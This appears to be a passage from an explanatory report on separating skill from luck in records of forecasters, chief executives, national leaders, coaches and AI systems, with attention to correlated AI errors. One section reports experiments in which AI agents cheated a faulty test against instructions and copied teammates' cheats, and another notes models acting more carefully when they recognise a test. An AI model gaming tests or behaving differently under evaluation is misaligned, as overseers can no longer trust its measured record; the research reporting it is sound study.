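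About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, which is more than the correlation of 0.65 between years would suggest. If scores followed a bell curve, that correlation would put only about 27% of one year's top 2% in the next year's top 2%. The rule for keeping the status may have been easier to meet than the rule for earning it. The project also put each year's top performers into elite teams, which probably helped them keep their status. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes these teams and reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, when shrinkage would predict a decline. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that there was some decline.

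Individual skill clearly persisted, but someone who joins a team of excellent forecasters may also improve by reading their arguments. An organisation that hires one superforecaster to work alone should therefore expect somewhat less accurate forecasts than the teams produced.

### The dispute over chief executives

Most chief executives run one company for a few years, so their results all come from the same company and period, unlike answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Observers readily credit leaders with these results, so researchers have tried to measure how much of the variation in company performance is associated with the person in charge.

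The usual measure of performance is return on assets, a company's profit as a percentage of what it owns. Researchers predict it first from the year, then add the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. At each step they note the increase in R², the share of the variance the prediction accounts for. The last increase is the "CEO effect". In a typical study from 2007, Crossland and Hambrick attributed 3.6% of the variance to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the company and 13.4% to the chief executive.

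Fitza (2014), in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, argued that this method attributes the effects of chance to the chief executive. He first found a CEO effect of 17.7% in data on large American companies from 1993 to 2012. He then replaced every return on assets with a random number, and over 100 such runs the CEO effect still averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only about 4 to 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

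The 13.3% arises because the method gives each chief executive a separate average, and an average of a few random numbers is rarely zero. In purely random data, each additional average accounts for a share of the variance equal to about one divided by the number of yearly results. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, repeated the exercise with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. The chief executives add 2,228 averages to the 1,399 for companies, and 2,228/20,348 is 11%, the same as the effect they found in random data. Their figure is lower than Fitza's mainly because they excluded people who served for only one year, whose average always equals their single result.

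Quigley and Graffin replied that better statistics remove this problem. Adjusted R² penalizes every additional average. A multilevel model estimates how widely chief executives' effects vary, much as the calculation for the 25 experts did, instead of fitting a separate average for each one.

| Measure of the CEO effect | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R² | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
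| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza's critics are right that Fitza subtracted too much. All the variance in random data is noise, but only a little over half of the variance in the real data was. The additional averages therefore fitted about half as much noise, and chance added about 6 points to the CEO effect instead of 11. Subtracting 6 points from 18% leaves 12%, close to the adjusted figure.

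However, the reply works only for luck that is independent from year to year, as Fitza's random numbers were. Real luck can last, as when a chief executive benefits from a product developed under a predecessor or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherits a recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin mention both examples and concede that their methods cannot separate such events from leadership, but they suggest that the events should cancel out, since luck will hide some executives' talent and exaggerate others'.

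Luck that lasts for a leader's whole term does not cancel out. Suppose half of all chief executives raise their company's return by 2 points and half lower it by 2, so the variance of their effects is 4. Now add term-long luck that is equally likely to raise or lower the return by another 2 points. A quarter of the executives end up at +4, a quarter at −4 and half at zero. The variance has doubled to 8, and a multilevel model would attribute all of it to the chief executives.

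Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. Quigley et al. (2021) still describe the effect as meaningfully large. Both sides accept that results differ between CEOs by more than independent yearly noise would produce. They disagree about how much of the remaining difference comes from leadership and how much from lasting luck.

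How a board should read one executive's record depends heavily on how much of the chief executive effect is skill. Suppose a company earned 5 points more on its assets than expected during a term of five or six years, about the average length in Quigley and Graffin's sample. Their multilevel model attributes 21.8% of the total variance to chief executives. If all of that is skill, the record's reliability is about 0.7, and the executive was probably worth 3.5 of the 5 points. If skill makes up only 4.5% of the total variance, in the middle of Fitza's range, and lasting luck makes up the rest of the 21.8%, the reliability is about 0.15, and the executive was probably worth 0.7 points.

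### Shuffling the terms of office

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, found a way to allow for lasting luck without having to describe it mathematically. Their test has four steps:

1. Give each leader a separate average for the outcome, such as economic growth, and record the R².
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, city or company, keeping each leader's years together.
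3. Calculate the R² again, using the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a higher R² than the real terms.

Suppose a company grows by 3% in each of two years under Ann and by 0% in the third year, under Bob. Each leader's average equals the growth in every year of their term, so the R² is 1. If we put Bob first but keep the yearly results the same, Ann's two years become 3% and 0%, and the R² falls to 0.25. When leaders matter, results tend to change when the leader does, so shuffling the terms worsens the fit. Good and bad periods unrelated to leaders fit the shuffled terms as well as the real ones, on average.

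The test needs leaders whose terms differ in length, because swapping Ann and Bob would have changed nothing if each had served two years. It also needs many leaders to give a useful p-value, because two leaders at one company can be ordered in only two ways.

An R² means little without this comparison. The mayors of large American cities "explained" 60.8% of the variation in employment growth, but when Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors' terms, the average R² was still 60.6%. There is therefore no sign that mayors affected employment growth. Both figures are high because some cities grow faster than others for decades, and growth in one year resembles growth in the year before. Any block of consecutive years in one city therefore has a distinctive average, whoever was mayor. Adjusted R² was still 53% with shuffled terms, because it corrects for the number of averages but not for lasting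 trends.

The shuffling test must keep each leader's years together. An earlier study of Chinese city leaders by Yao and Zhang shuffled single years instead, which breaks up the good and bad periods and makes the real terms look unusual by comparison. In simulations where leaders had no effect, even a modest resemblance between one year and the next made a standard significance test produce far too many false positives. The shuffling test that keeps years together produced about the expected number.

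### Results for politicians, executives and coaches

The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's results.

| Leaders | Outcome | R² with real terms | Average R² with shuffled terms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 |
| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
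| US governors | Income | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| US governors | Property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| US mayors | Property crime | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.718 |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Professional football coaches | Wins | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball coaches | Wins | 0.415 | 0.315 | under 0.001 |

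The evidence is strongest for coaches, who affected results in all six sports competitions that Berry and Fowler examined. National leaders also mattered, particularly in countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy (p = 0.006). Governors had no detectable effect on income or employment. Their effects on three of the seven outcomes, state revenue, federal aid and property crime, were significant at 0.05, but only the effect on revenue remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for seven tests. Mayors had no significant effect on any outcome examined.

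For chief executives, one of the nine outcomes tested was significant, but it is no longer significant after correcting for nine tests. That outcome was how much cash a company keeps, which is a policy choice rather than a measure of success.

A null result means little if the test could not have found a real effect. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, the test often missed leader effects that made up 5% of the variation, found most of those at 15%, and almost always found those at 25%. These percentages seem to be shares of the standard deviation rather than the variance. In their example, leader effects with a standard deviation of 1/9, added to noise with a standard deviation of 1, make up a tenth of the variation, but they would make up only 1/82 of the variance. If the other figures work the same way, 15% corresponds to about 3% of the variance.

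On that scale, the test should easily have detected the 22% reported by Quigley and Graffin, and probably even the 4 or 5% that remained in Fitza's analysis. But the simulated noise followed a bell curve and was independent from year to year, which made leader effects easier to detect than they would be in real company data. Giving each chief executive a separate average accounted for 14% of the variance in return on assets in Berry and Fowler's data, but 53% in Quigley and Graffin's, who had removed the most extreme 1% of results at each end. A few extreme results could therefore hide a real effect. The test is good evidence that earlier methods exaggerated the CEO effect, but weaker evidence that the effect is close to zero.

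### Replacement after bad results, and leaders who are all alike

The shuffling test assumes that results don't determine when leaders leave. Berry and Fowler use a simple model to examine what happens when this assumption fails. In the model, all leaders are equally able but get a second term only if the first goes well. Suppose 80% of terms go well. A failed first term always stands alone, so the leader's average equals that term's result, whereas shuffling often pairs the failure with a success. Leader averages therefore fit the real terms better than the shuffled ones, and the test finds leader effects that do not exist. If only 20% of terms go well, the error is reversed and the test can miss real effects.

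The size of the error depends on how strongly results affect departures. For chief executives, the link was very weak. A return on assets one standard deviation higher lowered the chance of departure the next year by about half a percentage point, from an average of 11%. For football coaches, a similar improvement in wins lowered that chance by 13 points, from 24%. Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who had no effect on results and left office at these rates. The test found false effects 3 to 8.5% of the time, when 5% would be ideal, so this problem cannot explain the strong results for coaches.

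Selection is a more basic limit on these comparisons. If every board hires equally good chief executives, no test that compares them will find a difference, even though replacing one of them with a randomly chosen person could ruin the company. The same may be true of leaders in democracies, if elections reliably keep out the worst candidates. An organisation that finds no differences between its experts has therefore learned only that they are similar, not that anyone, or any AI system, could do the job equally well.

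### When one coach's record is long enough

The shuffling test shows whether leaders differ but doesn't identify the good ones. To assess an individual, Berry and Fowler used another method on Bill Belichick, who had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons by 2016. People ask about Belichick because of his record, so the relevant probability is that at least one coach would do so well by luck. They simulated 10,000 football leagues in which all coaches were equally able, good and bad seasons tended to persist, and teams replaced losing coaches. A coach matched Belichick's average over 17 seasons in only five of those leagues.

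Short records did not rule out luck. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season in the league's history, but in 62% of the simulated leagues at least one coach did as well in his first season by luck. Walsh had a mediocre second season and never coached at that level again. George Seifert had the best first two seasons, and at least one coach matched him by luck in 57% of the simulated leagues. Seifert won another championship with the same team but later did badly with a different one.

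No coach's first four seasons were good enough to rule out luck. Paul Brown's record was good enough after five seasons (p = 0.008), and he remained successful for many years. Coaches suit this kind of analysis because they have a clear goal and many games a season. A single four-year term usually provides less evidence of a politician's or chief executive's skill.

### National leaders who died in office

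*Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) deals with the timing of departures by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The economy doesn't determine when these deaths happen, so changes in growth are unlikely to have caused the change of leader. Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

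Their estimate uses the same addition of variances as the one for the 25 experts. Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly growth and θ the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth. If successive leaders are unrelated, the change between two five-year averages has variance

2σ²/5 + 2θ²

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so noise alone would give a variance of 14.4. The variance of the changes in growth after leaders' deaths was 31% larger, at 18.9. The difference of 4.5 equals 2θ², which makes θ about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is a large effect for one person.

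Growth was as likely to rise as to fall after a death, and the average change was close to zero. When Jones and Olken pretended the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. The effect came from autocracies, where they estimated θ at 2.1 points, and especially from those without political parties or a legislature. They found no effect in democracies, although the sample was small and successive leaders there may have been alike.

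Berry and Fowler object that a leader's sudden death can disrupt an economy whoever takes over, and that this method could count the disruption as an effect of leadership. In their simulations, a modest disruption from changing leaders was enough to make a test of this kind give the wrong result. But the test they simulated compares each year with the one before. Jones and Olken left out the year of the death and used five-year averages, and their results generally stayed strong when they left out another year or two. Disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. The shuffling test, which uses all leaders, not only those who died, also showed that leaders matter for growth.

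### Why average growth says little about one leader

Even if leaders matter a lot on average, it may be impossible to tell which of them were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) remove regional growth from a country's growth in each year, then treat the remainder as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and noise. In their simulations, the three have standard deviations of 1.5, 1 and 5 percentage points, close to the values in real data.

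In the simulations, judging leaders by average growth in office gave a typical error of 3.22 points, while assuming that every leader was average gave a typical error of 1.50 points. Average growth did worse because most of it was luck, and taking it at face value treats that luck as skill. An additional point of average growth corresponded to only 0.18 points more growth due to the leader.

Shrinkage makes the figures useful again, but only slightly. Easterly and Pennings first subtract part of the growth that the country achieved under other leaders, and then multiply what remains by

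σ²(leader) / [σ²(leader) + (1 − γ)σ²(country) + σ²(noise)/T]

Here T is the number of years in office, and γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the country effect can be estimated from growth under other leaders. With their average γ of 0.57, the factor is 0.25 for a leader who served four years and 0.57 for one who served twenty. If growth over four years was 4 points better than expected, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The typical error with this method is 1.28 points, not much smaller than the error from assuming that all leaders are the same.

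Easterly and Pennings then applied the method to 646 real leaders who had served at least three years. For 602 of them, or 93%, the interval included zero. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the most positive contribution, and Raoul Cédras, who led a 1991 coup in Haiti that brought on crippling trade sanctions, had the most negative. Only 15 of the 44 leaders whose intervals excluded zero were among the 25 best or 25 worst by raw growth.

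Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not among the 44 leaders. China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders, and its growth varied greatly from year to year. Chad's economy shrank by an average of 16% a year for three years under Goukouni Oueddei, a worse result than Haiti's under Cédras. But Chad's growth was so erratic that even this could have been bad luck. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon appear among the clearly negative leaders partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time.

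Such results depend heavily on what counts as a fair comparison. The method also doesn't credit a leader for reforms that raise growth under later leaders, which may be especially unfair to Deng. Easterly and Pennings found that the list of leaders with clear effects often changed when they used other sources of growth data. The share of such leaders was more stable. It fell from 6.8% to 5.1% when they assumed that leaders affect growth after a one-year delay, and rose to 7.7% when they compared every country with the same worldwide growth rate.

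Autocrats did not dominate the list, although their effects on growth seem to vary more. The estimated standard deviation of leaders' effects was 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition, compared with 1.04 in established democracies. But the noise was almost twice as large, at 5.0 points compared with 2.6. Leaving aside the country effect, a four-year record has a reliability of about 0.23 in autocracies and countries in transition and 0.39 in established democracies, so results are a weaker guide to a leader's effect in the countries where leaders may matter most.

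## Allowing for errors an AI repeats across cases

A leader's record is usually too short to separate skill from luck. An AI system can make thousands of decisions in a week, but they all depend on the same weights (the model's internal numbers, set during training), the same training data, and often the same instructions and documents. If an AI quotes prices from an outdated list, it will get every affected order wrong, whereas a few of a thousand people working separately would probably notice the problem.

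A thousand outputs from one system can show precisely how it behaves, but they are not independent opinions about the right answer. A shared error is a mistake that the system makes in many cases for the same reason.

### What repeated runs remove

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into two parts:

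total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because the model is more likely to succeed on some cases than on others. Prediction variance arises because its answers to the same case differ between runs. Averaging the results of K runs divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged.

The AI in the worked example was right 68% of the time, so a single result has a variance of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. If 80% of that is data variance, running each of 2,000 independent cases once gives a standard error of 1.04 percentage points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.93.

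The part of the error that repeated runs cannot remove may be even larger. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates, and measured the errors in powers of ten. For the median model, 91% of the variance came from the average error on each question, which all its answers to that question shared. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas thirty unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

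The runs were independent of each other, but they scattered around a wrong value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near 2 million, although this explained only about a sixth of the shared part of the error. After the models discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error was almost unchanged, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off. Current models should make smaller errors, but averaging still can't correct an error that a model makes every time.

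### Prompts and models as sources of error

The wording of the instructions and the choice of model can also shift every result at once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. Without the terms for combinations, such as one model stumbling over one wording, it is

σ²(case)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(model)/M + σ²(run)/(N × V × M × R)

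for N cases, V wordings, M models and R runs of each combination. More runs reduce only the last term. More cases reduce the first and last, but not the two in the middle.

Suppose the AI's success rate varies across sensible prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one wording and 2,000 independent cases, the standard error is √(1.04² + 2²) = 2.25 points. Ten times as many cases would reduce it only to 2.03, while using four wordings, each on a quarter of the original 2,000 cases, would reduce it to 1.44. An organisation that will always use the one prompt it tested can ignore the variation from wording, but then the measured record describes the AI only under that prompt.

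The largest source of variance depends on the task. When AI judges rated the safety of other models' replies, Messing found that the choice of judge produced 44% of the variance, and judges' differing reactions to particular replies produced another 17%. Prompt wording alone produced less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, differences between questions produced about 80%, and prompt-related sources produced less than 3%. For the safety ratings, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeated runs cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

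Differences between runs of the same model and prompt matter more in open-ended work. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11 to 34% of the variance to them. They also matter more when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Wang found that prediction variance is then typically larger than data variance, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

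### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
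|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though they have no publicly stated connection.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people would agree on them more often than chance. Some apparent shared errors may instead be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question on which every model gave the same answer but the key had a different one. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors, but removing these changed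 the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a related measure, which applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they agree on 90%, the measure is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, and both are wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent. The paper refines the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option. It reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

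In the same study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Choosing a grader from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent grade.

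*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement on wrong answers. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What correlation does to a majority vote

If nine independent AI systems are each right 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority will be right about 88% of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for correlated voters:

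chance that the majority is right ≈ Φ[(p − 0.5)/√(p(1 − p)/n)]

Here p is each voter's success rate, n is the effective number of voters, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The formula for n is the same as for clustered cases, with voters in place of cases.

| Correlation between voters | Effective number out of nine | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
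| 0 | 9 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 76% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |

The approximation is rough when the effective number is small. For a single voter it gives 65% instead of 68%.

The last row uses the correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) among nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation in which the models erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the figure in the table partly because wrong votes can split between two options. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

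Using models from different developers lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. Adding many more models also helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, on similar tasks, the votes of 32 judges counted for only about as much as two independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on the accuracy of a majority vote when models share a source of difficulty. If each model is right 68% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.4, the majority will be right only about 73% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models.

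A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. In the Colombian law test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models gave the right answer. To use the best model instead of the vote, the organisation would still need to know in advance which model that was.

Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so two wrong diagnoses are less likely to match than two wrong answers on a test with three options. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined ranked diagnoses from five models, giving more weight to the models that had done better on other cases. The combined list had the right diagnosis in its top five more often than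 any single model's list, but its first diagnosis was right only about as often as the best model's.

Outside checks have to be able to overrule the models. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that replacing one vote with the result of an outside check can change the outcome of a panel with an odd number of judges only if the panel was one vote from deciding the other way. Correcting one vote would therefore not have changed the outcome in any of Kohli's 51 unanimous failures.

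### Agents that copy one another's conduct

AI agents that read each other's work can make the same mistakes, including ones they would not have made alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna did so anyway. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

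Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was only 12%.

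Most of the cheating neighbours were not planted, so the gap between 44% and 2% could partly have other causes. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Rejection reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

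The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

A count of independent cases should treat agents that share a file or a chat as one cluster. Vaid's networks contained 3,072 agents, but they provide closer to 12 independent cases for estimating how far cheating spreads through a network. The 7% rate for agents working alone would also have been a poor forecast of what they did in teams.

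### Experts share errors too

Experts learn from the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and ask each other for advice, so they can make the same errors. If the errors of any two of the 25 experts in the worked example had a correlation of 0.3, the panel would be equivalent to only about three independent experts on any one case. Replacing such a panel with one AI would therefore lose less variety than replacing 25 independent experts.

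AI models can also make the same errors as human experts. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that a language model trained on medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. It adds that even when clinicians and models are prone to the same kind of error, such as fixing on a first impression, they may not make it in the same cases, so hospitals have to test both on the same cases to measure the overlap.

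Zöller and colleagues compared physicians' and models' diagnoses for 2,133 written descriptions of patients. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis 51% of the time, but only 30 to 38% of the time when a given model had missed it. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's. A physician can therefore catch many of a model's errors, but fewer than if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. That doesn't show whether two physicians share errors as often as two models do.

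*The PERFORM Study* reports a higher correlation, 0.67, between the error patterns of medical residents and those of three leading models of the time in obstetrics and gynaecology. Correlations are usually higher between groups than between individuals, because averaging removes individual slips. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people's and models' errors were positively correlated. The researchers tried several prompts to make the models err differently from people, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

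Direct comparisons suggest that models share more errors than people do, but the comparisons have weaknesses. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from 100 people's answers to each item, which removes any tendency of particular people to err alike. Kohli also treated the majority answer of those 100 people as the right one, so most of them could never be wrong on the same item.

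In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 Metaculus questions, and contrasted it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. Forecast errors correlate partly because everyone faces the same outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no reasoning. A fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same questions, with the same measure used for both.

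In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared 16 models with trained experts who had rated the same primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to the experts'. A model's ratings of different qualities of a lesson also varied together more than the experts' ratings did, which resembles the halo effect. The experts watched videos while the models read transcripts, so some of the models' agreement may come from missing the same information.

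High average agreement with people can hide errors that AI judges share. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. For example, each judge rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct.

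An organisation can settle the question for its own work by having several experts and several models decide the same cases separately. The right answers should come from later events or from people outside both groups.

### The average and the size of a joint failure

Shared errors make the average error rate harder to estimate and cause errors to occur together. Collecting more data solves the estimation problem, but the errors will still occur together.

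Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 5%, or 50 errors in an average month. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7 errors, and a month with 100 errors would be extremely rare. If errors on any two decisions in the same month have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69. This could happen if the AI made about 27 errors in nine months out of ten and about 257 in the tenth.

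After 100 months, the organisation would know the average error rate with a standard error of about 0.7 points, but the next month would still have a one-in-ten chance of about 257 errors. Making more decisions each month would not help, because the variance of the monthly error rate can't fall below p(1 − p)ρ, which here corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.9 points. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same lower limit for votes by many agents.

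An organisation that can correct 100 errors a month could therefore reasonably prefer experts with a 6% error rate and nearly independent errors to this AI, even though the AI's average error rate is lower. If an error does the same harm whenever it happens, the average error rate is the right basis for comparison.

Joint failures can also spread across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

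### Records with no failures

An AI with no failures in 300 cases may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% level the record is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

If the 300 cases are 30 groups of ten, and a fault would affect all ten cases in a group, there are only 30 independent cases and the limit is about 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the organisation would need about 3,000 independent cases, or 30,000 in groups of ten.

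A perfect record gives no estimate of ρ either. Without an outside estimate, the evaluator can consider how many separate causes of failure the record could have revealed. For example, three hundred invoices from one supplier are unlikely to reveal errors the AI would make on another supplier's format.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on the error rate in a past set of decisions. If experts check 300 decisions drawn at random from last month's 20,000 and find no errors, last month's error rate was probably below 1%, however correlated the decisions were. This limit does not apply to next month, when errors may have a different cause.

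### When a record stops applying

A new model version is a new decider, even under the same product name. So is an old version with new instructions, tools or documents, if these affect its decisions. The old record is still useful, because successive versions probably share many strengths and errors. But suppose success rates typically rise or fall by 5 percentage points from one version to the next. Then even an endless record of the old version is only as informative about the new one as 0.218/0.05², or 87, independent cases decided by the new version. The 2,000 decisions in the worked example would be less informative than that.

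New kinds of case cause a similar problem. If the AI's results differ by type of case, the evaluator can recalculate the average for a new mixture of known types, but not for a type missing from the record. Scores on general tests are a weak substitute for the missing record. Hardy and Kim chose to study classroom lessons partly because lesson transcripts are rare in training data. When they combined ratings from several models, giving more weight to models that scored better on tests of teaching knowledge made the ratings align less closely with how much pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt together accounted for only 15% of the error they measured, so changing either offered limited help.

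A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. This extra care then affects all the test cases but not ordinary work, so adding more test cases can't reveal the problem. Evaluators can make test cases resemble real ones, down to the file names and small mistakes, and compare the results with a random sample of real decisions. If the AI makes more errors on similar cases outside the tests, the test record is not a reliable guide to its performance in real work.

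### Checks to run

The first check is to reword some cases without changing the right decision. An evaluator could take 200 cases, write two new versions of each, and run all three versions twice. This produces 1,200 answers but still only 200 cases. If answers often differ between two runs of the same version, run-to-run noise is high. If they differ more between versions than between runs, the wording is affecting the answers. If the AI gets a case wrong all six times, more runs or rewording probably won't remove the error.

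Separating the effect of wording from random variation between runs requires running each version twice. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each version once, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

The evaluator should also try several versions of the general instructions, and one or two other models, on the same cases. Agreement between them is only weak reassurance. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options or made the models' choices more random, the nine judges together still had about 2.2 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

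Finally, someone should read the errors and group them by cause. In the worked example, 400 of the AI's 640 errors came from one type of case that it always got wrong. Correcting that fault would raise its success rate from 68% to 88%, and may be much easier than correcting 400 unrelated mistakes. If nobody can correct it, the organisation could send those cases to the experts. If the experts got their usual 64% right, the combined success rate would be 80.8%. But they may find the same cases hard, so the organisation should test them on a sample first.

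## Checking whether one record was copied from the other

An AI system that has access to a panel of experts' answers can match the panel without any judgement of its own. An organisation that then replaces the experts will lose the source of the AI's accuracy. To check for this, the evaluator has to measure incremental skill, which is accuracy beyond what a decider could reach by copying an answer it was shown. The same check applies to experts who see an AI's advice before they decide.

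### How experts' answers reach an AI

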